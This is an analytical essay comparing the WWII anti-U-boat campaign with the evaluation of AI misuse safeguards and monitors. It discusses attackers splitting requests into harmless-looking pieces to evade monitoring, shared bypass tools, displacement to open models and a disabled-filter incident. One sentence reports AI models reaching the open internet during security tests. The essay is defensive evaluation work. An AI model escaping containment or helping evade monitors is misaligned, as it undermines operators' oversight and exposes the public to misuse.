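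Patrols took 78,000 man-hours for each U-boat sunk, and building a U-boat took at least 250,000, but comparing these figures leaves out this delay. In June 1942 aircraft sighted 26 U-boats in the Bay and sank none, so that month's flying would look wasted if only sinkings were counted. The Allies flew 104,080 hours over the Bay in 1942 and 1943, at about 33 man-hours for each hour in the air. If the patrols saved 145 merchant ships, each ship saved took about 24,000 man-hours.

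The Germans recovered some of the lost time by using tanker U-boats. A single tanker could keep ten other U-boats at sea for another month and spare them a total of 20 crossings of the Bay. In the model, removing the tankers reduces total sinkings from 1,703 to 1,219, and doubling their number raises the total to 2,050. Both changes are larger than any produced by new receivers or by different ways of crossing the Bay. The Allies used deciphered messages to find and sink the tankers, so every boat that had relied on them again lost more time to evasion.

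### How far to trust the model

The model's base case is 57 ships above the true total, so an effect of seven ships is too small to take seriously. McCue compares runs with one another rather than with history, because an error that affects both runs equally cancels out. That is a good reason to trust the larger differences more than the totals, but it doesn't help with errors that affect one run more than another.

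One such error is that the model has aircraft sinking nearly twice as many U-boats in the Bay as they really did. This error probably overstates the benefit of the sinkings, in which case delay would account for an even larger share of the patrols' benefit. The model also relies on the fitted curve for the losses of ships sailing alone, which make up about four-fifths of the merchant ships sunk in the base case, and the curve cannot explain how U-boats found them. Finally, the model leaves out boats based in Norway and puts no value on the lives of U-boat crews, although a German admiral could hardly have ignored them.

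Another problem with the surfaced-crossing run is that the Allies do not respond in it, and their flying hours stay the same as in reality. U-boats crossing on the surface month after month would have been much easier to find, so Coastal Command would probably have sent more aircraft. The extra 115 sinkings are therefore better read as what the Germans might have gained before the Allies noticed.

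### Two ways to dismiss a useful defence

That run comes close to the solitaire fallacy, the mistake made by the critic of the American radar balloon, who treated smugglers as a natural phenomenon. Unlike rain, smugglers change their route to avoid a defense, so a balloon may have made their work much harder even if they never went near it.

The other error is to reject a measure because an opponent will eventually counter it. Herbert York, writing about nuclear weapons, described a "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one more innovation will bring a permanent advantage. McCue thinks that people who took this warning too far fell into a "fallacy of the second-to-last move" by foreseeing the countermeasure and concluding that the innovation wasn't worth making. The Allies never had a permanent advantage in the Bay, but they had several temporary ones, and McCue argues that such a sequence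 can be just as useful.

Delay alone can help the defender if targets are becoming harder to attack. In one run, which McCue extended to May 1944, the Germans withdraw their U-boats in May 1943 to wait for better equipment. They sink 1,682 merchant ships instead of 1,756, because fewer ships are sailing alone by the time the boats return. Similarly, an AI company that delays an attacker for two months may give software makers time to fix the flaw the attacker meant to use.

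The size of the temporary advantage still matters. Suppose a filter would prevent 20 harmful projects a week until attackers get round it. If they take six weeks, the filter prevents 120 projects, which may well justify two weeks of engineering. If they take an afternoon, the engineers should work on something else. McCue also describes the opposite way to waste effort, in which designers try to defeat every countermeasure anyone can imagine and never finish. A company that won't release a filter until nobody can think of a bypass will have the same problem.

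### Two hundred attackers

Suppose 200 people try to misuse a model in a month. With no safeguards, each would complete two harmful projects, or 400 in all. The company introduces account monitoring, which catches 60 of them before they finish anything. The other 140 complete two projects each, for a total of 280.

The attackers then learn to divide their work into small, harmless-looking requests, and the company now catches only 10 of them. If the new method slows the remaining 190 attackers to one project each, the total falls to 190. If it doesn't slow them, they complete two each and the total rises to 380.

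| Situation | Caught | Projects completed | Projects prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 400 | – |
| Monitoring, before attackers adapt | 60 | 280 | 120 |
| After they adapt, if evasion halves their output | 10 | 190 | 210 |
| After they adapt, if evasion costs nothing | 10 | 380 | 20 |

The company's records look the same in the last two rows, with detections down 83 per cent, but the monitoring prevents more harm than before in one and has almost stopped working in the other. In the better case it prevents 210 projects, 20 by catching people and 190 by slowing the rest. The break-even point is 280 projects shared among 190 people, or about 1.5 each. The change of method therefore leaves the public better off only if it reduces each attacker's output by more than about a quarter.

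To find out which row it is in, the company could ask testers to complete whole projects with and without the new method. If dividing up the requests raises the time for a project from 12 hours to 24, attackers who were already working as fast as they could will complete half as many. But some attackers may be limited by something other than working time. A fraudster who spends most of the month moving stolen money might not be slowed by another 12 hours of work, just as a slower crossing mattered less to a U-boat that would otherwise have been waiting in the docks.

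Software also gives attackers an advantage that U-boat crews lacked, because they may need to develop a bypass only once, whereas submerging slowed every U-boat on every crossing. If one person spends 40 hours writing a program that splits up requests automatically and then gives it away, that is about 13 minutes of work for each of the 190 attackers. A company that finds its attackers working slowly should therefore check whether anyone is selling or sharing a tool that would make them fast again. Such a tool would help them as tankers helped the U-boats, and stopping it might achieve more than many bans.

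### From hours of effort to expected harm

The AI Security Institute's *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full method for including the effort of evasion in an estimate of harm, using a hypothetical developer. The attackers are novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

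Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would need. Testers try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has got answered after each hour spent getting round the safeguards. Constant bans would interrupt the test, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. A second team estimates how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods the team could not use.

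The developer also needs to estimate how long the project would take with an unprotected assistant, how long people would be willing to persist, and how many would succeed without the assistant. These estimates come from experts and from tests of what the model can do.

Suppose twenty novices a year attempt some attack. With an unprotected assistant the work takes 20 days, and 12 of them would persist that long. One in ten of those who finish succeeds, which gives 1.2 successful attacks a year. Safeguards add 30 days to the work. Only three people would persist for 50 days, so the expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.3. If there would have been 0.1 successful attacks a year without the assistant, the assistant's contribution has dropped from 1.1 to 0.2, even if the safeguards never caught anyone.

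The full model uses curves instead of single numbers:

added harm = a × D × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, and *f(t)* is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The chance of success after time *t* is *p₁(t)* with the protected assistant and *p₀(t)* without any assistant. The safeguards affect *p₁*, because someone who needed 20 days to reach a given chance of success now needs 20 days plus the time spent on evasion. The paper's printed formula for harm without the assistant uses the curve for an unprotected assistant instead of *p₀*. This must be a slip, since it would make a dangerous assistant with weak safeguards appear to add no harm.

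After release, the developer keeps testing and has one month to respond if the estimated risk is on course to exceed its limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a bypass that works on everything. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices who began to benefit from the bypass still had a lot of work to do. A month would be far too long to respond to an attack that takes a few days, and they leave that problem open.

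The hypothetical developer also buys bypasses on the black market if the price falls below what a novice might pay. The price is also useful evidence, because it directly measures what evasion costs someone without the skill to find a bypass. A fall from $5,000 to $50 would be a warning even if the developer's own testers still found the safeguards as hard to bypass as before.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its six assumptions are false. Two of these matter especially when attackers adapt. One is that the number of attempts a year is fixed, although a well-publicised bypass might encourage more people to try. The other is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected assistant, and only take longer. Real attackers might find a plan that needs less help. The developer can allow for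 this by choosing pessimistic inputs, but if every input is pessimistic, the estimate will make models that are safe enough to release look too dangerous.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker can also avoid the effort of evading one model's safeguards by using another model. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November of a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security testers had written the software to help defenders. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, but they worked faster and at lower cost.

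The warning does not show that safeguards drove these people away from the leading companies. They may have chosen open models because those models were cheap. An earlier NCSC assessment had judged it almost certain that most hacking groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models in the years to 2027. Better evidence of displacement would be a rise in attacks using open models soon after a company tightened its safeguards, especially if the attackers had tried that company's model first.

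The company cannot monitor or block someone who runs an open model on their own computer, but a person who buys resold access is still using the company's model, through an account that may have passed every identity check. The company could look for accounts whose requests seem to come from dozens of unrelated people. If it finds and closes the resellers' accounts, it raises the price of access for all their customers at once.

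Suppose the company with 190 active attackers, each completing one project a month, tightens its safeguards again and 80 of them leave for an open model. The number of projects completed on the company's own model falls to 110 a month. The total across both models depends on how many projects the 80 complete on the open model.

| What the 80 complete elsewhere | Projects on this company's model | Projects in total |
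|---|---|---|
| One each | 110 | 190 |
| One for every two people | 110 | 150 |
| Two each | 110 | 270 |

The company could report a 42 per cent fall in every case. The public gains only in the second, where the open model is less capable or harder to use. In the third, the attackers have escaped the monitoring that was slowing them down, so the new safeguard has made things worse. Dönitz reasoned similarly as the attacker, writing in a war diary passage quoted by McCue that "The enemy powers' shipping is one large whole", so it did not matter where his U-boats sank it.

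Displacing attackers benefits society when they lose something they can't easily recover, such as ability, money or time. This is most likely when the company's model can do something dangerous that no other available model can. The benefit may last until a comparable model appears with weaker safeguards. For help that many models can give, such as writing a convincing scam email, one company's safeguards may do little except protect its reputation.

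The safety case does not settle this question, because it measures the difference that a single assistant makes. Two companies might have equally capable models and equally poor safeguards. With either model, attackers would complete 100 harmful projects a year, and with neither they would complete none. If either company withdrew its model, the attackers would all use the other, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds no harm. Yet together they make 100 harmful projects possible. A regulator would have to run the calculation for both models at once, because neither company has the other's data.

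## When secrecy or a faulty detector misleads the evaluator

A regulator who obtained both companies' data could still reach the wrong answer if one company's detector did not work, or if somebody had left a source of information out of the figures. Both problems arose in the U-boat war. The German navy spent much of 1943 trying to work out why aircraft kept finding its boats, and settled on several wrong explanations. The figures Allied analysts used did not record when codebreakers had located a U-boat first.

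### How the German navy misread its receivers

The Metox receivers on U-boats could not detect centimetre radar, and one commander realised this almost at once. *German Search Receivers and Radar* quotes his message of 7 March 1943: "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless." Other commanders assumed that an aircraft had no radar if Metox detected none. In May one reported that aircraft "without radar" had twice flown at his boat in the dark, and in September another reported five such attacks.

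According to McCue, a better receiver, Naxos, made the Germans' confusion worse. He dates it to May 1943 and says it was designed for the right wavelength but was not sensitive enough to detect the new radar. When it detected nothing, the Germans took this as evidence that no such radar was in use. The Navy history dates Naxos to September, after the Germans had recognised the threat. If that date is right, only the older receivers can have misled them. In both accounts, the Germans relied on negative results from receivers that could not have detected the radar.

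The German navy had the means to check its receivers. The German air force had taken an intact centimetre radar from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in early February, and German scientists soon worked out how it performed. Naval engineers could have switched the radar on and moved a receiver away from it until the signal faded. The navy did not make the connection until September, a delay that *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* calls "unexplained".

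Meanwhile, the navy pursued other theories. One was that the radar now made a sound too high for operators to hear in their headphones, so engineers added a visual indicator, the "Magic Eye", to Metox. By chance, some Allied naval aircraft in the Mediterranean were using such a signal. The Magic Eye detected them, and for a couple of months the German experts apparently believed they had solved the problem. But the Magic Eye did not help boats facing centimetre radar in the Atlantic.

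Crews had also seen a dull red glow from attacking aircraft, which suggested infrared detection. When the British learned of this suspicion, they planted false evidence to confirm it. The Germans coated U-boats with a paint meant to absorb infrared, and McCue reports that the paint made the boats easier to find by radar.

The most damaging theory was that aircraft were homing on radio waves from the Metox receiver. A British prisoner told his captors this, and German tests showed that an aircraft could detect a Metox from 30 miles away. A radio order of 13 August 1943, preserved in *Enclosure to the Kriegstagebuch of "U-230"*, the boat's war log, said the suspicion was "further confirmed" and banned the receiver in all sea areas. Commanders had to remove an essential part and lock it up. The Allies had considered homing on Metox but gave up the idea as impractical.

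The German tests showed that aircraft could home on Metox's radiation, but not that they were doing so. A better test would have been to switch Metox off on some boats and compare how often aircraft attacked those boats and the rest, much as Coastal Command had switched its radar off in alternate weeks in 1941. Instead, the navy banned the receiver on every boat at once, which left no boats for comparison. Sightings then fell, mostly because boats were staying submerged and creeping along the Spanish coast, but in September the U-boat command credited the replacement receiver. In November the navy restricted the replacement too, although it gave off only about a twenty-fifth as much radiation as Metox.

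The Germans began a proper investigation in February 1944, when U-406 sailed with a radar expert, his staff and a full set of experimental receivers. The Allies sank the boat and captured the expert.

Allied crews made the opposite mistake. In November 1942 some radar contacts disappeared before the aircraft reached them, and many people assumed that U-boats could detect centimetre radar. The Germans had not yet thought of building a receiver for it.

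### The puzzle of January 1942

Allied analysts had a different problem, because their own side was keeping a secret from them. The table covers the Bay of Biscay in the first five months of 1942. The sweep rates, in square miles per hour, are calculated from McCue's data with the same formula as before.

| Month | Sightings | Flying hours | U-boats present (Allied estimate) | U-boats present (German records) | Sweep rate (Allied estimate) | Sweep rate (German records) |
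|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 350 | 9 | 3.94 | 206 | 471 |
| February | 3 | 500 | 5.5 | 4.50 | 142 | 173 |
| March | 4 | 400 | 6.5 | 4.65 | 200 | 280 |
| April | 10 | 800 | 7 | 5.13 | 232 | 317 |
| May | 16 | 1,000 | 6.5 | 4.61 | 320 | 451 |

January was an ordinary month by the Allied estimate, but by the German records it was the best of the five and nearly three times as good as February, although the aircraft had the same equipment in both months.

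January was also the only month of 1942 in which the British could consistently read the U-boats' Enigma messages. McCue conjectures that commanders used the messages to send aircraft where U-boats were likely to be, and that someone gave the analysts an inflated number of U-boats so that the resulting success would not look suspicious. McCue cites no order to alter the figures.

The sightings alone give it little support. At the average sweep rate for February to April, based on German records, 350 hours of flying would have produced about three sightings, and five or more would happen by chance about one time in six. The estimate of nine U-boats is harder to explain. The Allies overestimated the number of U-boats in all five months, by 22 to 41 per cent from February to May but by 128 per cent in January, when their intelligence should have been at its best. Someone may have altered the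 estimate, or the people who compiled it may not have had access to the deciphered messages.

McCue compares this with an American case in which analysts received true statistics on the hunt for U-boats off the east coast. The official explanation for the hunters' success was radio direction-finding, but the analysts saw that the results were too good for that and correctly concluded that the explanation was a cover for a much more powerful source. The true figures therefore put the secret at some risk. If the British did inflate their figures, they protected the secret by making analysts' measurements wrong.

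### What the missing information did to the statistics

The American analysts' postwar successors measured some of the effect. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a top-secret study circulated in the US Navy in 1953, explains that wartime data did not identify which information came from deciphered messages. Analysts had therefore averaged the number of aircraft it took to hunt a submarine across cases where codebreakers had located it and cases where crews had to search. A planner who used that average would send too few aircraft to an area where no deciphered messages were available.

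The study first examined the Germans' reading of Allied convoy messages. It covered 266 North Atlantic convoys between July 1942 and March 1944, excluding the summer of 1943. It counted a convoy as compromised if the Germans deciphered useful information about it within about a week. The search rate in the last column is the U-boats' equivalent of the sweep rate.

| Convoys | Number | Found by U-boats | Share found | Search rate (square miles per U-boat per day) |
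|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not compromised | 168 | 43 | 26% | 1,750 |
| Compromised | 98 | 48 | 49% | 2,850 |
| Compromised and chosen as targets | 28 | 22 | 79% | 4,450 |
| All convoys | 266 | 91 | 34% | 2,350 |

The third row is part of the second. It probably exaggerates the value of the messages, because Dönitz may have chosen convoys that were already close to his boats. The study estimated that U-boats might have sunk about 100 fewer ships from these convoys if the Germans had read no messages.

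The best estimate of what U-boats could do unaided is 2,450, from uncompromised convoys in the second half of 1942. The overall average of 2,350 is close to this because two secret sources of intelligence biased it in opposite directions. The compromised convoys raised the average, while from the start of 1943 the Allies lowered it by reading German messages and steering convoys away from the packs. An analyst who knew about neither source would have been almost right by luck, and could not have known when the two effects would stop cancelling out.

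Allied use of deciphered messages was harder to measure. From June to mid-September 1943, American escort carriers hunted U-boats in the mid-Atlantic. A U-boat whose position the Allies had recently deciphered faced a 3.7 per cent chance of attack each day, compared with 2.1 per cent for other boats. The first figure rests on only nine attacks, and a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

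The comparison may also understate what the messages contributed. In July the carriers found several refuelling meetings without a timely message. The Operations Evaluation Group gives much of the credit to earlier messages, from which the Allies had learned how the Germans arranged such meetings. The July attacks count as unaided in the statistics, although the hunters were using knowledge from those earlier messages.

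The study found no usable measure for the defence of convoys. U-boat packs found convoys in 16 of 20 cases where the Allies had timely deciphered messages, and in 15 of 17 where they did not. But a successful diversion could leave a pack searching empty water while other convoys passed safely, and this comparison would miss that benefit. Nearly every convoy changed course at least once, and the records did not show which changes were due to deciphered messages and which to direction-finding, air reconnaissance or ice.

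Dönitz saw the effect of these diversions but misjudged the cause. In the first two weeks of January 1943 his boats found only one convoy. He correctly concluded in his war diary that the enemy must have left the usual routes. He thought it "quite inexplicable" that they had kept to those routes for so long, and treated the change as something he should have expected.

### Testing a monitor before trusting its silence

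An AI company that searches its traffic for a new kind of misuse and finds none is in the same position as a U-boat crew listening to Naxos. Suppose 20 accounts are misusing a model this way. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of such accounts would almost never miss all 20, but one that catches 5 per cent would miss them all more than a third of the time. The company cannot tell from a report of no cases which of these monitors it has.

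The company can tell whether its monitor is good or poor by testing it on known cases. If staff run 50 examples of the suspected misuse through the system, a good monitor should catch about 40 and a poor one two or three. Planted accounts can also help estimate how common the misuse is, but here the company only needs to know whether the monitor works. Staff should start with blatant examples and make them gradually subtler to find where the monitor stops detecting them.

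The examples should pass through the whole system. A filter that scores well on a file of test conversations may never receive traffic from a new product, or its alerts may go to an inbox nobody reads. Any update can introduce such faults, so the company should repeat the check regularly.

Known cases also have to resemble the misuse that worries the company. The Magic Eye passed a real test, but against the wrong aircraft. Similarly, catching many fraudsters in a consumer app does not show that a detector can find people who split up their requests through the programming interface. If the company has no examples of the method it suspects, it should report that the monitor is untested against that method rather than report finding no misuse.

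Attackers can also plant false explanations, for instance by boasting online about a bypass they never used. The company should try to reproduce the bypass, but reproducing it would show only that it could work, as the tests on Metox did. To find out whether attackers are using it, staff can search stored conversations for it, or block it for a random half of accounts and see whether misuse falls more in that half.

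### Telling evaluators where the leads came from

Besides using detectors, a company may receive names from the police, another company or an informant, and may have good reason to protect the source. In an invented example, reviewers examine 1,000 accounts. A confidential partner supplied 100 of them, and 50 of those turn out to be misusing the model. A filter flagged the other 900, and nine of those are misusing it.

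| Source of lead | Accounts reviewed | Misuse found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential partner | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Filter | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% |

An evaluator who sees only the last row will think the filter is about six times as good as it is. The company might then rely on the filter in a new product that the partner knows nothing about.

The evaluator doesn't need to know who the partner is. The company can label each case "source A" or "source B" and say that A is unavailable for the new product. It should also mark cases in which a tip taught staff what to look for, because those cases can otherwise be wrongly credited to the filter, as the July attacks were. If even a label would reveal too much, the company can have a cleared evaluator calculate the results separately. Leaving out a number and saying so is much better than changing it, since others may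 use the altered figure for years without knowing it is wrong.

### What to publish about safeguard tests

Companies already tell independent testers more than they tell the public. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6, its testers saw OpenAI's exact policies, but the public did not learn how many hours each round of testing took. The institute has also presented results for a model it did not name.

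There is good reason to withhold a working bypass, because anyone who reads it can use it until the company fixes it. There is less reason to withhold the number of hours testers spent, the rules for counting a success, the false positive rate and which safeguards were switched on. These details are of little use to an attacker, and outsiders need them to notice, for example, that a company has quoted results for a model without its filters. The model's name falls in between, since publishing it shows attackers where to look but also helps customers choose.

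Secrecy can delay an adversary's response. The Germans took about seven months to recognise centimetre radar, and they would have been quicker if the British had announced it. But much of that delay came from poor communication between the German services, and an AI company cannot expect its attackers to be as disorganised. The company can sometimes tell that a secret has leaked from how quickly attackers react. In March 1943 Dönitz cancelled an order a few hours old and sharply changed his boats' course to meet a convoy that had just been diverted. American codebreakers, who were reading his orders, concluded that he was reading Allied messages. If attackers abandon a method within hours of an unannounced change to a silent monitor, the company should look for a leak.

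How much a company should publish also depends on what attackers can find out for themselves. They can discover a filter that visibly blocks requests in an afternoon, so hiding its existence gains the company very little. They learn much less about a monitor that reviews conversations later and sends no response, and publishing its exact rules could help them avoid it. Outsiders cannot test such a monitor from an ordinary account, because an account that stays open may have escaped detection or may still be waiting for review. The company should therefore let independent testers run known cases through the monitor and see which ones it flagged. The testers should be free to say publicly whether the company's summary matches what they saw, even if they cannot publish the cases.

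## Judging safeguards when serious misuse is too rare to count

An independent tester with full access to a company's records may find no biological attack to count. Wartime analysts rarely had this problem, because U-boats sank 2,750 merchant ships in 68 months, or about 40 a month. Blackett could compare days with and without air cover because U-boats had torpedoed 98 ships on the 81 days he studied, whereas one ship would have been too few for a useful comparison.

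### Which wartime measures still work

Measures that depend on completed harm don't work when the harm is this rare. An evaluator cannot calculate harmful projects prevented, an exchange rate or a change in losses from a total of zero. Detection rates fail too, because a random audit of 100,000 accounts would probably miss the handful of people planning a biological attack. Even after an outbreak, investigators might never learn that an AI model had helped. Measures of attacker effort still work, because testers can record how long a bypass takes without waiting for an attack. But they measure harm only indirectly, so someone still has to judge how many attackers would be stopped by the hours a safeguard adds.

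McCue could compare the dates of Dönitz's orders with the monthly sightings. AI attackers have no common commander, so their methods may change slowly, and a company may be unable to trace the change to any event in its logs. Averages across all attackers are also less informative because the attackers differ so much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. With AI's help, some individuals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, so investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from its sophistication. Tests with defined attackers still work, because the evaluator knows whether the tester was a novice with an ordinary account or an expert with 40 hours.

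Fitting most U-boats with the Metox radar warning receiver took months, but attackers can copy a bypass at once, so the average time needed to find one is a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. Better measures are the time the best tester needs and the time between a bypass's first use and its repair. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state group had used AI to run largely autonomous attacks. By the following September, Anthropic had found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, and free software reproduced much of the approach. It may have spread faster than these dates suggest, because they record when Anthropic noticed the spread.

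### Zero known incidents

If catastrophic attacks happened at random, averaging three a year, about one year in twenty would pass without any. A year with no attacks is therefore strong evidence only against rates of three a year or more. If investigators traced only one attack in ten to an AI model, a year with no known cases would be compatible with an average of up to 30 a year. To show with the same confidence that the average is below one a century, an evaluator would need about 300 years without an attack, during which the models, attackers and safeguards all stayed the same.

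That last condition is the hardest to meet. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses a similar problem with natural pandemics in a passage quoted in the blog post *Exaggerating the risks*. The fossil record suggests that such pandemics had less than a one in 2,000 chance per century of destroying humanity, but modern life has changed the conditions behind that estimate. *Exaggerating the risks* objects that losing a reassuring argument does not show that the risk is high. For the risk to reach 1 per cent, it would have to be at least 20 times the old limit. Likewise, a clean record with last year's AI models is weak evidence about this year's, but the lack of reassurance is not itself evidence of danger.

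A lack of public cases can also reflect what companies choose to publish. Zimmermann's (2026) *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* quotes Anthropic as saying that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of such potential misuse. Anthropic's decision to publish then raised the number of public cases from zero to five in a day. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI* reports that the company banned the accounts involved.

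Even the figure of five is uncertain. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, one scientist asked for help in May with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. The scientists had hidden the purpose of their research and bypassed a ban on users in their region. This is some evidence of bad intent, but a scientist in a banned region might also hide harmless work to keep access. As Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* explains, vaccine research can look much like weapons research, and Anthropic chose to err on the side of caution. A less cautious company could have reported fewer cases from the same conversations.

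### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An evaluator who can't count attacks can test how much a model helps people with the work an attack would require. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study run in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

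The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

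The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the researchers later added a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better.

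| Estimate | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, from the counts alone | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

None of these estimates shows a clear effect of AI, but none rules one out. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, a ratio of 2.62 would mean about 17 per cent succeed with it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

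Results for the smaller steps were more informative. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. In DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

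The trial bears only indirectly on safeguards, because the models ran without their safety filters. It estimates how much help a perfect safeguard would have prevented, at least among novices. To measure a real safeguard, the researchers would need a third group using the models as customers receive them. They would also need many more people, about 430 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. A company that can't afford a trial that large could instead compare how far participants progress through the stages, provided it doesn't report completing an early stage as if it were producing a virus.

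### What newer models change

When the trial began, Anthropic's newest model was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic now says that models of that generation were well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous biological research. In September 2026 it said that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The trial does not contradict that assessment, because it tested older models.

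SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that successive models have kept improving on biology tests, even when refusals count as failures. But better test scores may not carry over to the laboratory. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus when they used a leading model. The trial of 153 novices suggests that writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Newer models may give fewer wrong DNA sequences, though, which would remove one obstacle that held those novices back. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore cannot safely be applied to a model released in late 2026.

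Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But they could not work on it outside their sessions, which made it harder.

### Expert forecasts

An evaluator can also ask experts to estimate what nobody has measured. The safety case for a hypothetical assistant uses such estimates for several of its inputs. In a companion study to the trial, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. A rate of 27 per cent would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. The experts badly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but they may have been right about how much AI helps, since the ratio of their two forecasts, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval.

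The experts' errors also differed between tasks. Hong and colleagues found DNA assembly and virus production harder for novices than expected, and cell culture easier. Halving every estimate, as McCue did with radar ranges from trials, would therefore make some forecasts worse. An evaluator can instead ask experts to predict the results of trials already under way, then give more weight to those who predict well. Until the results are in, it is better to publish the full range of their estimates than the average alone.

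### Common fraud and a few skilled attackers

Fraud is frequent enough to count, but a company's success in stopping it can be a poor guide to how well the company would stop rarer misuse. Suppose its safeguards stop 950 of 1,000 fraudsters. That rate is little help in predicting whether the company would stop two virologists who want to make a weapon, because they can phrase their requests as ordinary research, check the answers themselves and spend months on the project. The company may also have different safeguards against biological misuse, which can be much harder to get past. Results for fraud could therefore make protection against biological misuse look either better or worse than it is.

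How much a failure against skilled attackers matters depends on how much of the danger comes from them. Montague (2023) discusses an argument by Sandberg and Nelson that most of the danger from biotechnology comes from large numbers of weak attackers, though each is a very small threat. Sandberg and Nelson noted that this might not hold if one step of the work is much harder than the rest. In an invented example, 100,000 novices each have a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, and 100 experts each have a one in 1,000 chance. The novices contribute 0.01 expected catastrophes and the experts 0.1. A safeguard that stops 99 per cent of the novices and none of the experts would cut the expected total by only 9 per cent. If each novice's chance were one in 1 million, the same safeguard would cut the total by about half.

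A better proxy would involve people with similar skill and persistence. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members already had the hardware and expertise. They hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. The safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude why it had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

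This is much better evidence than fraud cases are of how safeguards perform against skilled attackers. It may still understate the protection against biological misuse, because Anthropic had only recently added filters designed for conventional weapons. An evaluator could collect such cases, record which evasion method worked in each, and have testers try those methods on the biological safeguards.

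### Near misses

A safeguard can also fail without any known harm. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so staff who counted blocked requests would have seen no reason to worry.

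Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Even if all 62 were real misuse, that would be about one case per 2 million exchanges.

The filters were off, so they cannot explain this low figure. It is weak evidence that few contractors wanted this kind of help. But the contractors had gone through some screening, most did not know the filters were off, and Sonnet 5 may have missed subtle cases. The rate among the public could be higher, particularly if word of such a gap spread. Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contracting firms.

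The incident is stronger evidence about the safeguards. It showed that a single setting could disable two layers at once. A test that sent known harmful requests through the contractors' system would have revealed this much earlier. A company should record the cause of each near miss, how long it lasted, how many people could have exploited it and what prevented harm. If only luck prevented harm, the company should treat the case almost as seriously as an attack.

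Counting causes can be more useful than counting incidents. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search for security tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. The models, not users, caused these incidents, but the search shows that a company can find very rare events in stored records. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so a company that fixed only those tests without examining how the partner built them might soon have a fifth incident. Reported near misses can also rise because staff are looking harder, so a rise alone should not count against them.

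### The disagreement over Mythos 5.2

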